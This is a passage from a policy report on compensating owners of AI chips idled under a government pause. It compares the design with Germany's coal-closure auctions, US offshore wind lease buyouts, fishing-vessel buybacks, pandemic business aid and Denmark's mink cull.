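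| June 2023 | 542 | 280 | 89,000 |

(Awards could exceed the target because the regulator accepted the last winning plant whole.)

Prices depended on how many owners bid. In September 2020, bids exceeded the target and winners received €66,259 per megawatt on average, well under half the ceiling. In January 2021, no winner received more than €59,000. The April 2021 round drew too few bids, so every valid bid won. An owner who expects such a shortage has no reason to bid below the ceiling. The average rose to €102,799, and at least one owner received the full €155,000 ceiling price.

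The last three rounds of Germany's coal closure auctions all attracted less capacity than the government sought, with a combined shortfall of 28 percent. High electricity prices had probably made it more attractive to keep plants running, while the maximum allowed bid was falling.

Even so, the auctions cost much less per gigawatt than the lignite contracts. If every winner from October 2021 onward received the ceiling price, and every winner in January 2021 received €59,000, all seven rounds together cost less than €900 million for 10.7 gigawatts, or about €80 million per gigawatt. Germany told the Commission that the lignite contracts cost an average of €483 million per gigawatt, six times as much.

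Competition explains only part of that difference. The lignite sum also covers mines, and lignite plants are cheaper to run, so they had more profit to lose. The threat of unpaid closure probably mattered a great deal too. Hard-coal owners could take a payment now or keep earning uncertain amounts for a few more years and then close without compensation, whereas the lignite owners RWE and LEAG were negotiating over closures that the government did not want to order without their consent.

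### Paying owners who would have closed anyway

Some auction winners would have closed without the money. The lowest winning bid in January 2021 was zero. The power company Uniper had announced in January 2020 that it would close its Wilhelmshaven plant by the end of 2022 and its Heyden plant by 2025. Heyden won in the first auction round and Wilhelmshaven in the second, and together they made up about a quarter of the winning capacity in those two rounds.

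Not all of this was waste. Uniper made its announcement just as the cabinet approved the coal bill, so it may already have had the auctions in mind. Heyden also stopped selling electricity four years earlier than Uniper had promised, although it too came back for a time in the energy crisis. Such winners can't be counted reliably, because that would require knowing what each owner would have done without the law.

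The auction design limited the damage in two ways. An owner about to close has little to lose, so competition pushes it to bid low. Even if every winner in January 2021 had been closing anyway, the government would have wasted at most €89 million. The auction also divided each bid by the plant's past emissions, which put plants that hardly ran at a disadvantage. A compute auction could similarly divide each bid by the computing work the chips did in the previous year, which would make it hard for owners to be paid for shutting down machines that were already idle. Neither safeguard works when there are too few bids, because then every bidder wins.

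The most surprising winner was Moorburg in Hamburg, one of the most modern coal plants in Europe. Vattenfall had opened it only in 2015, at a cost of around €3 billion. Both of its units, about 1,600 megawatts in total, won in the opening round. Vattenfall's bid is not public, but no winner in that round received more than €150,000 per megawatt, so the company got at most €240 million, or 8 percent of the plant's cost.

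Vattenfall had good reasons to accept so little. The construction money was gone whether or not the plant ran. Electricity was cheap in 2020, carbon allowances were getting more expensive, and the company had already written down Moorburg's value by about SEK 9 billion that year. Waiting would have meant a lower ceiling and eventually no payment. (With hindsight it sold too early, since a modern coal plant would have earned a fortune in 2022.)

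An owner's bid therefore depends on what it expects to earn, so even a new asset can be cheap to close if its prospects are poor. Paying owners to idle AI chips would have been expensive in late 2026, when the chips still earned high rents. After a crash, owners of nearly new chips might bid as low as Vattenfall did.

### Refunds for US offshore wind leases

In 2026, after federal courts blocked its attempts to stop offshore wind development by executive order, the Trump administration began paying companies to give up their seabed leases. By early August the total was roughly $3.9 billion, according to *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases* (McDermott, 2026).

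| Leaseholder | Agreement in 2026 | Payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies | March | 928 |
| Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind | April | 885 |
| Invenergy | June | 765 |
| Duke Energy | June | 129 |
| RWE | August | 1,220 |

TotalEnergies got back exactly what it had paid for its leases, $795 million for one off New York and $133 million for one off the Carolinas. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior and TotalEnergies Agree to End Offshore Wind Projects* (2026), the company first had to invest the same amount in American oil and gas. This condition seems to have changed little, since Latitude Media reports that receipts for spending already under way were enough. According to Tamborrino's *Interior notches new offshore wind settlement in Carolinas* (2026), Duke got only a partial refund and is to spend the money on the power grid.

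A refund is easy to calculate and needs no forecast, but it is based on money already spent, which Vattenfall had to ignore at Moorburg. RWE gave up its American leases because it saw no way to get permits for the foreseeable future. A lease in that position is worth little, and in an auction its owner might have accepted a small fraction of the purchase price. Canary Media's *Trump’s $4B in offshore wind buyouts spur legal blowback from states* reported that a business professor at Berkeley compared the payments to spending billions "to shoot a corpse". Invenergy had abandoned one of its four leases in November 2025, seven months before it agreed to the payment.

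The companies can fairly answer that the government itself had made the leases worthless by refusing to let anyone build, and that it would profit from its own obstruction if it could then buy them at their reduced value. TotalEnergies described the payment as the return of its own money. The dispute is about the valuation date, and owners of AI compute would have the same argument with a government that talked down the value of their chips for a year and then offered to buy them at the market price.

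The legal basis for the payment is weaker than the case for paying something. The money came from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for court judgments and settlements against the United States, so Congress did not have to vote on it. The fund normally pays for contract disputes, takings claims and the like, according to *Ahn Testimony*. TotalEnergies had not sued, but the Interior Department stated in the settlement that it would have suspended the projects on national security grounds and that the company would then have sued for breach of contract.

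Tony Irish, a former lawyer at the department, thinks this fails. *Trump's $1B deal sinking offshore wind draws legal scrutiny* (2026), from Rep. Huffman's office, reports his point that the leases had not gone through the five-year suspension that the offshore-leasing statute normally requires before a cancellation. If TotalEnergies had asked for a shorter suspension, there would have been no dispute to settle. The payment was also unusually large, since Interior's settlements from the fund averaged less than $10 million between 2012 and early 2017. The administration defended the deals in a statement to ABC News (2026), saying that the Justice Department had reviewed and approved them.

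Seven states led by New York sued in June over TotalEnergies' New York lease. California later sued separately over Golden State Wind's $120 million refund. On September 22, eight attorneys general filed two more lawsuits, challenging the Invenergy and Bluepoint deals (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Files Lawsuits Challenging Illegal Offshore Wind Buyouts*, 2026). The states also accuse developers of colluding with the administration (DiGangi and Lutz, *States sue Trump administration, developers over offshore wind lease buyouts*, 2026). No court had ruled on the payments by late September.

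*Trump admin pays out $1B offshore wind settlement* (Farah, 2026) reports that Treasury records showed the $928 million payment to TotalEnergies by the end of April, about five weeks after the deal. Chip owners would need to be paid about that quickly, and the German contracts paid far more slowly. But the administration achieved this speed by avoiding Congress, and Irish thinks a later government could try to recover the payment, so a lender would hesitate to rely on it. Congress could make payments almost as fast and much safer by approving a fund for idled compute in advance.

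### Could a reverse auction work for AI compute?

A reverse auction works best when the government needs only a small part of what owners could offer. Germany's opening round sought about a fifth of the country's hard-coal capacity, so it could do without almost any single bidder. Buterin's soft pause would idle at least 90 percent of compute, so the government would need every owner that holds more than 10 percent. Each of these owners could set its own price without colluding with the others. With a target of 20 percent, only an owner with more than 80 percent would have this power.

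A high target would be expensive even if every owner were small and bid honestly. Suppose the 20 gigawatts assumed earlier for the United States consist of four equal groups of chips, each a year older than the last. Owners of the newest chips lose $13.5 billion per gigawatt in a 12-month order, as in the example site. If revenue falls 30 percent with each year of age and avoided costs stay the same, the losses per gigawatt for the older groups are $9 billion, $5.9 billion and $3.6 billion. The table assumes that the government pays every winner the price of the highest bid it has to accept.

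| Share idled | Price per gigawatt | Total payment | Owners' actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3.6 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| 50% | $5.9 billion | $59 billion | $47 billion |
| 90% | $13.5 billion | $243 billion | $133 billion |

At 90 percent the government would overpay by $110 billion, because owners of old chips would collect the price of new ones. Paying each winner its own bid, as Germany did, would not solve this, because owners of old chips would know that nearly everyone was going to win and would raise their bids, as bidders did in April 2021. Separate bid ceilings for each type and age of chip would help, but then officials would be setting the prices, and the auction would add little except delay. Officials would also have to rank bids using computing power instead of gigawatts, since a newer chip does more work with the same electricity.

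The government could regain its bargaining power by threatening, as Germany did, to idle every owner that doesn't win and pay it nothing. No owner would then be indispensable, and bids would fall sharply, but they would no longer measure losses. An owner that stood to lose $1,350 million, and thought it had a 20 percent chance of winning full compensation in court, should accept about $270 million to give up its claim, so the auction would in effect pay owners not to sue. This might be a good bargain for taxpayers, but it would leave weaker owners unable to pay their lenders, and it depends on courts accepting the unpaid order.

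Germany also combined the two methods, letting lignite units of up to 150 megawatts bid in the hard-coal auctions while it negotiated contracts with RWE and LEAG. A government could likewise sign contracts with the few companies that own most AI compute and let hundreds of smaller owners bid. Officials would then not have to value every small site. This would not reduce the power of the largest owners, who would still have to agree to a price or face an order.

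If the goal is to idle 90 percent of compute, it may make more sense to auction permits for the 10 percent that can keep running. Owners would compete for the permits, and the winners' payments could help compensate those who have to shut down. An owner with a large share of the compute could no longer hold out for more money, because the government could sell the permits to others. But the highest bidder might be a developer who wants to train a more powerful model, which the pause is meant to stop. The permits would have to exclude such training, and inspectors would have to be able to check for it. The auction also wouldn't work with Buterin's all-or-nothing switch.

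## Paying fishing vessels to stay in port or leave the fleet

For decades, governments have paid fishing vessel owners to stop fishing, usually because a fleet could catch more fish than the stocks could sustain. Under a tie-up payment, a vessel stays in port for a set period and can then fish again, much as chips could run again after an idling order. A buyback removes the vessel from fishing permanently. Many buybacks had disappointing results because fleets regained the fishing power that had been removed.

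### EU rules on stopping and leaving

Regulation 2021/1139 of the European Union (2021) created a €6.1 billion fisheries fund for 2021 to 2027. Member states can use a limited part of it for both payments, on different conditions:

| | Tie-up payment | Buyback |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing required beforehand | 120 days over two years | 90 days in each of two years |
| What the owner must do | Stop all fishing for at least 30 days in a year | Scrap the vessel or refit it for other work |
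| Limit on support | 12 months per vessel in 2021–27 | No time limit, since the exit is permanent |
| Return to fishing | Allowed when the period ends | The license is gone, and the owner may not register any vessel for five years |

Tie-up payments are available only for listed reasons, such as conservation measures, emergencies and natural disasters, and a poor market is not one of them. The articles on these payments do not set the amount, but the member state must check that the vessel actually stopped fishing and avoid overpaying an owner who uses it for something else in the meantime. The owner of an idle data center might similarly fill spare halls with ordinary servers or resell its contracted electricity, and a statute should subtract that income from the compensation.

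Trackers show whether a vessel has left port, and the EU fund can help pay for them. A power meter would similarly show whether a large AI site was running, because its chips draw so much electricity. It would be less useful for a small cluster in a building full of other machines, where inspectors would have to check the chips themselves. EU law also makes owners repay aid if they commit a serious fishing offense within five years of the last payment. A similar rule could apply to anyone caught running chips that the state was paying them to keep off.

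The activity test would need to change for chips, because a site that opened last year would not have two years of use but might hold some of the most powerful chips in the country. A few months of metered use would be a better test. The 12-month limit would also leave owners unpaid for half of a 24-month order.

Crew members who worked at sea long enough can receive buyback money too. They must then stay out of fishing for five years, and those who return early repay a proportionate share.

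### Ireland's buyback after Brexit

Ireland lost fishing quota under the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom. In July 2022 its fisheries minister announced a voluntary vessel buyback with €60 million in direct payments and up to €20 million in tax relief. The minister later told the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament, that the aim was to remove up to 8,000 gross tonnes (a measure of a vessel's enclosed volume) from the fleet. An industry task force had advised that removing this capacity could make the remaining fleet viable again.

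The scheme was open to certain types of licensed vessel that were at least 10 years old. The task force recommended paying at most €12,000 per gross tonne, including crew payments and scrapping costs, with a reduction for the vessel's age. The minister told the Oireachtas in January 2023 that the reduction was necessary because EU guidelines tied the payment to the vessel's current market value.

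The scheme shrank as owners considered their offers:

| Stage in 2023 | Vessels | Gross tonnes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made, January | 57 | – | almost €75 million |
| Offers accepted, May | 42 | 6,870 | €64 million |
| Owners proceeding, November | 39 | 6,300 | €60 million |

By November, 35 vessels had left the fleet, according to figures given to the Oireachtas. The scheme was on course to reach 79 percent of its target at about €9,500 per gross tonne. An earlier Irish buyback removed slightly more tonnage, 6,913 gross tonnes, for €36.6 million, or about €5,300 per tonne, the minister told the Oireachtas (2009).

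Some owners were angry that their offers fell well below the maximum. Owners who had already received Brexit tie-up payments had to pay them back, according to Afloat's *42 owners accept fishing vessel decommissioning offers*. The Irish fisheries agency said an EU rule required this.

The same problem would arise if a government idled chips for a year and then decided to buy them. In the earlier example, a site's chips would earn $2,800 million over their remaining life, and the order removes $1,350 million of that. If the state has already paid for the idle year, it should buy the chips for the remaining $1,450 million. Paying $2,800 million would compensate the owner twice for the same year. The state could instead make the owner return the first payment, but then it should pay the full $2,800 million.

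Applying Ireland's minimum age to AI chips would be a mistake. A 10-year-old trawler can still catch plenty of fish, but 10-year-old chips contribute almost nothing to the computing power that an order is meant to reduce.

### A loan repaid by the vessels that kept fishing

In 2003 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) offered to buy out US West Coast trawlers that caught groundfish, such as sole and rockfish, along with any permits their owners held for crab and shrimp. Congress provided $10 million, and the owners of the vessels that stayed in the fleet covered the other $36 million through a 30-year federal loan.

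NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2003) sets out the auction rules. NMFS divided each bid by the vessel's average revenue in its three best years between 1998 and 2001, then accepted bids starting with the lowest score until the money ran out. A $300,000 bid for a vessel that earned $600,000 a year would rank ahead of a $200,000 bid for one that earned $250,000. The auction retired 91 vessels and 239 permits for $45.7 million, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*.

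The buyback could go ahead only if groundfish, crab and shrimp permit holders, including those who had bid to leave, voted to take on the loan. More than 85 percent of voters approved, knowing how many vessels would leave and how much each fishery would owe. Since then, fish buyers have deducted a fee from what they pay for each landing and passed it to the government. The law capped the fee at 5 percent of the catch's value.

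This arrangement can work because the remaining vessels can catch the fish that the departing ones would have caught. Holland, Steiner and Warlick, in *Can vessel buybacks pay off*, tested whether the gain was worth the cost. The departing vessels had taken around 40 percent of the catch of several valuable species. From 2011 to 2014, the remaining fleet earned about $5.3 million a year from the departed vessels' share before fixed costs, and $2.4 million after. Repaying the groundfish part of the loan on time required $2.9 million a year. The researchers concluded that the true gain lay between the two estimates and probably exceeded the cost, though they did not model what would have happened without the buyback.

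The loan still grew for years. NMFS was slow to write the rules for collecting the fee, which added about $4.2 million in interest to the groundfish debt before anyone paid. Early fees covered only the interest, and the debt rose from $28.4 million to $32.5 million by 2011. Later fees more than covered the interest, and NMFS also reduced the principal by $5.9 million in 2020 under a federal spending law. The crab and shrimp fisheries finished repaying their shares between 2012 and 2017. The groundfish fee had fallen to 2.25 percent by January 2025.

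The fee also, in effect, made vessels that fished for Pacific whiting subsidize the others. They paid about $1.9 million a year, although the buyback had removed less than 6 percent of the whiting catch and they gained only about $0.2 million after fixed costs.

Owners who kept their AI compute running could pay a similar fee, which would go to those who stopped. Whether the fee would raise enough depends on how much compute the government idles. The calculation below uses the earlier assumptions of 20 gigawatts, $15 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt and $13.5 billion in lost profit, with a 7 percent loan and steady rents.

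| Share idled for 12 months | Lost profit to repay | First-year interest | 5% fee on owners still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $54 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion a year |
| 90% | $243 billion | $17 billion | $1.5 billion a year |

The fee would repay the loan in under six years at 20 percent, but at 90 percent it would fall far short of covering the interest. Even if every owner paid the fee once the order ended, it would raise only $15 billion a year. Rents for the few chips still running would rise sharply, so the government could charge their owners far more than 5 percent. But to cover the loss within the year, revenue from those chips would have to rise eightfold and all of it would have to go to the idled owners.

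Fishing vessels that stayed in the fleet could catch more for decades, whereas compute owners who kept running would benefit only until the idled chips came back. A government should therefore have the fee rules ready on the first day of the order. To avoid the whiting problem, it could charge each owner a share of the increase in its rents since before the order. A cloud company locked into old fixed-price contracts would then owe little.

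Owners have little reason to accept such a loan if they think taxpayers will pay instead. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a chapter in a 2007 book, gives an anecdote from Norway, where vessel owners had a preliminary plan to finance a buyback themselves but shelved it when they learned the authorities were willing to use public money.

### How fishing power came back

The EU's fishing fleet became better at catching fish even as it shrank. The European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011) examined the 12 countries that made up the EU in 1992. By 2008, their fleets' tonnage and engine power had fallen by 29 percent. But better technology had increased what a vessel could catch by about 3 percent a year, or 60 percent over the whole period. The auditors therefore estimated that the fleets' real fishing power had risen by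 14 percent (0.71 × 1.60 ≈ 1.14).

Chips improve much faster than trawlers. If an owner retires 1,000 old chips and buys 400 new ones that are each three times as fast, the number of chips falls by 60 percent but computing power rises by 20 percent. A buyback should therefore pay for computing capacity removed, measured in operations per second, and a limit on the remaining capacity should use the same unit. Better software would still let the remaining chips do more, and payments to chip owners cannot prevent that.

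Most of the EU countries in the audit had set their payments by tonnage alone. This tends to attract owners of inefficient vessels, who give up less income for the same payment. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that the vessels sold were often older and less productive, and that many of their owners were close to retirement anyway. The American method of dividing bids by past revenue reduces this problem. It would be less reliable for chips, whose revenue depends heavily on when the owner signed its contracts.

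Unused licenses also allowed fishing capacity to return after a buyback. One commenter on the West Coast plan estimated that at least 100 Oregon crab permits were not in use. Another worried that owners would spend their buyback money on crab and shrimp permits and lease them to other vessels. NMFS replied that it had no legal authority to stop this, or to stop the owners from fishing again with a different vessel. For AI compute, the equivalents are chips in storage, chips on order, and sites with a power connection but no machines yet. An idling order should cover all of these, even though their owners have lost little or no revenue and would receive little compensation.

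Owners who stay can also upgrade their vessels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls "capital stuffing". The EU auditors found a British vessel that had been fitted with a better propeller system using a modernization grant. It went faster, and its skipper said it caught more fish. To prevent this, current EU rules bar owners from using aid to buy an engine more powerful than the old one, and someone must physically inspect the new engine. If a government exempted some AI sites, it would similarly need to set a computing limit for each site and require approval for any change to the chips or the network that connects them.

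In Denmark, the buyback rules led owners to add capacity back to the fleet. Under a scheme to help with high fuel prices, owners had to invest at least as much as their buyback payment in modernizing vessels or acquiring new ones. They scrapped 34 vessels, and the aid helped finance six newly built ones and four imports. Denmark reported a 43 percent cut in capacity, but its starting figure included unused rights to buy vessels. The tonnage of actual vessels rose 16 percent, from 5,742 to 6,639.

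Governments could ban owners from buying replacements. The EU bars owners who accept a buyback from registering another vessel for five years, which would cover most of an AI chip's useful life. But a company could get around a ban by buying through a subsidiary, or its competitors could buy the new chips. Ireland's earlier buyback let owners reinvest if they bought an equal amount of capacity already on the fleet register. A compute register could similarly require anyone switching on a new cluster to permanently retire an equal amount of computing capacity for which the state had not paid.

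Such a limit has to match the equipment in use. The EU's ceilings were so high that its fleet could have grown by almost 200,000 gross tonnes in 2009 without breaking them. A temporary idling order could use a simpler rule that let owners buy replacements but not switch them on until the order ended. As the earlier figures on stockpiled chips showed, this would protect the pause but could halve rents afterwards.

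### Whether buybacks work

Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, compared programs around the world and found that similar aims had produced very different designs, with large effects on the results. Holland's later study of the West Coast cites this review among the sources for a common criticism: even when a buyback raises profits, the profits attract new investment that wears away the gain. The later study adds that theory and research on completed buybacks have generally confirmed this. (Owners who expect another buyback may also build more.)

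The gains from buybacks have lasted longer where each vessel also had a fixed share of the catch. Australia's southeast trawl fishery already had such shares, and the gains from its 1997 buyback persisted. The US West Coast adopted catch shares in 2011, and average yearly profit per vessel outside the whiting fleet more than doubled, from $26,800 in 2009–10 to $58,400 in 2011–14, although the buyback does not explain all of the increase. Denmark's fleet shrank by 27 percent between 2003 and 2009, mostly without buyback money, after the country let owners trade their quotas.

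The limit on fishing therefore probably did more than the payments to keep capacity down. Payments could make an idling order fairer and easier to pass, but a voluntary compute buyback without a limit on new chips would probably fail the way many fishing buybacks did.

### Paying for equipment that had already stopped

The EU auditors also found that buyback money had gone to vessels that were no longer fishing. France paid €1.28 million for one whose navigation license had expired almost two years before the authorities accepted the application. Spain paid €1.61 million for one that fire had disabled nine months before the application. It still passed the activity test because it had fished for more than 120 days in the year before. In England, an owner had already moved a boat's license to another vessel, so the authorities advised licensing the boat again, and it qualified after nine days.

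A compute scheme could face the same claims, because chips fail and owners keep broken ones. Officials should require a brief test run of each chip shortly before the order, as well as records of past use.

Several French vessels were active but caught almost none of the fish the scheme was meant to protect. One had landed 447 tonnes in three years, but only half a tonne was cod. A government that wanted to slow AI training could waste money in the same way by paying for graphics chips in small clusters that nobody would use to train large models.

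Denmark and Spain also let owners take the buyback payment and then sell certain fishing rights for use on other vessels. The payment rates did not reflect the value of those rights. A data center's power connection could be just as valuable to a buyer with new chips, so a buyback should either include the connection or subtract its sale price from the payment.

Poor records made this harder to police. Britain had scrapped 65 vessels with EU aid by the time of the audit, but its entries in the EU fleet register still listed three of them as active and showed the other 62 as having left without aid. France's entries wrongly showed 87 of its 155 scrapped vessels as having left without aid. These errors mattered because capacity removed with public money was supposed to lower a country's ceiling permanently. A chip register would need to record each chip's serial number and location, and whether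 the state had paid for it.

The register should also track chips when they are sold. An American vessel that left through the buyback can never fish again, even under a new owner, because the restriction is attached to its title. It also cannot move to a foreign registry. Under the looser EU rules, vessels that received aid cannot move to a foreign flag for five years. A buyer abroad could switch on an AI chip within days of delivery, so a buyback that left chips intact would need an export ban from the day of payment.

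## Paying businesses closed during the pandemic

In 2020, governments ordered restaurants, hotels and shops to close for weeks or months and then let them reopen, much as an idling order would temporarily shut down data centers. Courts mostly found that the owners had no right to compensation. Governments paid many of them anyway, because healthy firms would otherwise have gone bankrupt before they could reopen. Officials had to handle hundreds of thousands of firms at once, so they used simple formulas based on past revenue, fixed costs or payroll.

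### Three formulas

Germany closed restaurants, bars, gyms and theaters on November 2, 2020. For each week of closure, it paid most firms 75 percent of their average weekly revenue from November 2019, and they could earn up to 25 percent of their old revenue before the state reduced the payment. Restaurants received 75 percent of their past table sales only, but could expand their deliveries without losing any aid. In an example from PwC's *BMF veröffentlicht FAQ zur außerordentlichen Wirtschaftshilfe November*, a pizzeria that had sold €8,000 of meals at its tables and €2,000 of takeaway food received €6,000. Germany also paid firms it hadn't ordered to close if they earned at least 80 percent of their revenue from the closed firms.

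The European Commission let member states pay firms' uncovered fixed costs under section 3.12 of its Temporary Framework, the emergency rules on State aid. A firm qualified if its revenue had fallen by at least 30 percent from the same period in 2019. The state could pay up to 70 percent, or 90 percent for a small firm, of the fixed costs that remaining sales, insurance and other aid had not covered. The Commission capped the total at €3 million per firm in October 2020 and had raised the cap to €12 million by November 2021. States could base payments on forecast losses but had to settle the final amount from audited accounts.

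Denmark began reimbursing firms' fixed costs in spring 2020. Firms that had lost at least 35 percent of their revenue received 25, 50 or 80 percent of those costs, depending on the size of the loss. Firms that had to close and had no revenue received 100 percent. The cap was DKK 110 million, or about €15 million. A later political agreement, *Aftale om udvidelse af hjælpepakker*, extended the terms for closed firms to businesses that other restrictions had in effect shut down, such as trade fairs. Cloud companies that rent idled chips would probably ask for the same treatment.

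The United States based its aid on payroll. Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), a firm with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, to a maximum of $10 million. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government forgave the loan if the firm kept jobs and wages close to their earlier levels and spent at least 60 percent of the loan on payroll and the rest on costs such as rent. The government also forgave loans to firms that cut jobs at first but restored them by the end of the year.

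### A restaurant and a data center

Suppose a restaurant normally earns 200,000 euros or dollars in ten weeks. It spends 70,000 on food and other avoidable costs, 70,000 on payroll, and 40,000 on rent, interest and other fixed costs, which leaves a profit of 20,000. The government then closes it for ten weeks. It sells nothing but keeps all its staff on full pay, so it still has costs of 110,000.

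| Formula | Payment | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of past revenue | 150,000 | +40,000 |
| 90% of uncovered fixed costs | 99,000 | −11,000 |
| Ten weeks of payroll | 70,000 | −40,000 |

If the government pays this restaurant a share of its pre-closure revenue, the restaurant makes twice as much profit closed as it did open, because the formula doesn't subtract the cost of food it no longer buys. Germany reduced such gains by subtracting wage support for the same month from the payment. The highest rate that avoids overpaying is the share of revenue left after subtracting the costs a business avoids by closing, which is 65 percent for this restaurant.

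For the example data center, lost profit is 90 percent of revenue because switching off chips saves little. Three-quarters of its annual revenue would be $1,125 million, which is more than its fixed costs of $1,000 million but less than its lost profit of $1,350 million. That rate would therefore be a reasonable compromise for chips, although it was too generous for many restaurants.

Last year's revenue would be a poor base for compensation. An owner that had since doubled its chips would receive half the intended amount, while one whose rental prices had fallen by 30 percent would receive over 40 percent too much. Officials could instead use revenue from the last few months before the order became likely.

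Payroll support would help the data center very little. If its staff cost $20 million a year, ten weeks of payroll would come to less than $4 million, compared with about $190 million in fixed costs over the same period.

The EU's fixed-cost formula fits better because it counted depreciation as a cost, although it excluded one-off write-downs. At the formula's 70 percent rate, the data center would receive $700 million for a year if aid were not capped. The cap was €12 million, which would cover only about five days of the center's fixed costs. EU law also lets governments compensate for damage directly caused by an exceptional event, with no set limit, if the Commission approves. Germany used this provision to raise the maximum to €52 million for firms it had closed, enough to cover about three weeks of the data center's fixed costs. A compute scheme in the EU would need to use the same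 provision with a far higher limit or none.

### What speed achieved in the United States

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) on March 27, 2020, and the government guaranteed about $500 billion in loans within roughly two months. It did this by having banks process the applications and by asking firms only to certify that the pandemic had substantially affected them. Of employers with fewer than 500 workers, 94 percent took a loan, whether or not they had lost much business.

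Autor and colleagues used records from ADP, which processes pay for more than 26 million American workers, to measure the Paycheck Protection Program's effect on jobs. They compared firms with 401 to 500 employees, which could usually get a loan, with firms of 501 to 600, which usually could not. Employment fell equally fast in both groups until the program began. About a month later, it had fallen by roughly 4 percent less in the eligible group, but the difference had disappeared by September.

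This comparison could miss larger effects on small firms, which tend to have less cash. A second comparison therefore covered firms with fewer than 50 employees, some of which received loans early while similar firms were still waiting. Five weeks after approval, employment at the firms with loans was about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. About two-thirds of that effect came from firms that stayed open or reopened because of the loan, at least for a while.

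Combining such estimates, Autor and colleagues concluded that the program preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (one job for one year) at $169,000 to $258,000 each. Only 23 to 34 percent of the money reached workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to the firms' owners, creditors and suppliers.

That is a bad result for a program meant to protect paychecks, but it matters less for one meant to compensate owners, which is supposed to pay owners and their lenders. The more relevant failure is that the government paid firms that had lost little or nothing. An idling order would mostly avoid this problem, because officials would know which sites they had ordered to stop.

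Other researchers found that loans also had a larger effect on jobs when firms received them even slightly earlier. In 2021, Congress reserved further loans for firms that had lost significant revenue. These loans were better targeted, but Autor and colleagues found no sign that they increased employment, and suspect that the money came too late, when the economy was already recovering. They think Congress was right to put speed ahead of accuracy in 2020, and that it had to choose between them only because the government lacked the records to identify firms in trouble. A government that registered AI compute before any order would already have such records.

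The banks tended to serve existing customers first, so larger firms generally got their loans sooner. If officials running a compute scheme started with the biggest sites, smaller chip owners, who may have the least cash, could wait longest.

### Fraud, final accounts and clawbacks

Lending quickly made fraud easier. In June 2023, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the agency that guaranteed the loans, estimated that $64 billion of PPP lending, or about 8 percent, was potentially fraudulent. The estimate for a separate disaster-loan program, in which the agency lent directly, was $136 billion. The agency disputed these figures and put likely fraud across its pandemic programs at $36 billion. The estimates differ partly in what they count as fraud, since a suspicious application may turn out to be legitimate.

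Germany tried to limit fraud by requiring most firms to apply through a tax adviser, auditor or lawyer. According to a paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament (2025), these advisers had to submit both the application and the final account, to prevent mistakes as well as abuse. The government paid limited advances from late November 2020 and most of the balance from January 2021. It recalculated each payment once the firm's real figures were known and clawed back any excess.

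The recalculation was still going on more than five years later. By July 1, 2026, Bavaria had closed 94 percent of its 361,454 accounts, according to IHK München's *Schlussabrechnung Corona-Wirtschaftshilfen* (2026), statistics from the Munich chamber of commerce, which handles the state's claims. It had paid out €11.9 billion in total. The chamber's June figures give results for the group of programs that includes the November aid:

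| Result of the final account, June 1, 2026 | Accounts | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State paid more | 54,012 | €293 million | €5,400 |
| Firm had to repay | 48,916 | €521 million | €10,700 |
| Little or no change | about 96,000 | – | – |

These repayments do not measure fraud. IHK München classed €294 million of them as expected. *Corona Wirtschaftshilfen*, by Bavaria's retail association, Handelsverband Bayern, explains that the filing system showed firms in advance whether their actual sales would lead to a repayment. The other €227 million was unexpected, for instance because a firm turned out never to have qualified.

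Bavaria had reclaimed about €580 million across all its business aid by January 2026, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Drucksache 19/9843* (2026), a government answer to the state parliament. That is around 5 percent of what it had paid. The first estimates were therefore roughly right overall, though about half of the firms in the table received too much or too little.

Collecting repayments is harder than calculating them. ntv's *Hamburg fordert rund 300 Millionen Euro Corona-Hilfen zurück* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Hamburg was demanding about €300 million back and some 25,000 of its claims were still open. Some firms must repay everything because of a missed deadline. In April 2026, a court in Würzburg held that a firm had no final right to its November aid without a complete final account submitted on time, even if its tax adviser was to blame for the delay (VG Würzburg's *Rückforderung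 der Novemberhilfe bei nicht fristgerechter Schlussabrechnung* (2026)).

Baden-Württemberg unlawfully made some recipients repay their pandemic aid, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Rückerstattung ab sofort möglich* reported in late 2026 that they could now apply to get the money back. In October 2026, Germany's federal auditors complained that officials still hadn't adequately shown whether recipients of the spring 2020 emergency grants, which had fewer checks, had used the money properly (*Rechnungshof kritisiert Abrechnung der Corona-Soforthilfen*, 2026).

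Austria's problem with aid caps is the most relevant to large chip owners. EU caps apply to a whole corporate group, but some Austrian groups received more than the cap because their companies had applied separately. Kurier's *Corona* (2026) reported that 193 groups, comprising 1,200 companies, might have to repay up to €106 million. The supreme court had recently confirmed that aid to one of them, a roadside restaurant business, exceeded the cap. Delcheva's *Koste es, was es wolle* (2026) reported that about 70 similar cases were pending. Data center owners often put each site in its own company, so a compute compensation statute would have to state whether any cap applied to the site, the company or the group.

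### Denmark's mink cull

Denmark closed its entire mink farming industry. On November 3, 2020, the government decided to kill all the country's farmed mink, about 15 million animals, because health officials feared that a mutated coronavirus spreading on the farms could make future vaccines less effective. The law at the time let officials cull infected herds and those nearby, but not healthy herds elsewhere. The government admitted this within days, and the responsible minister resigned. Parliament didn't pass a law authorizing the wider cull until December 21, when most of the mink were already dead.

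In January 2021, the Danish government and four other parties agreed to compensate mink farmers in full, whether or not the cull was legally an expropriation that required the state to pay. Their agreement, *Aftale om erstatning mv. til minkavlerne og følgeerhverv berørt af COVID-19* (Finansministeriet, 2021), let each farmer choose between closing for good and going dormant.

A farmer who closed received three amounts:

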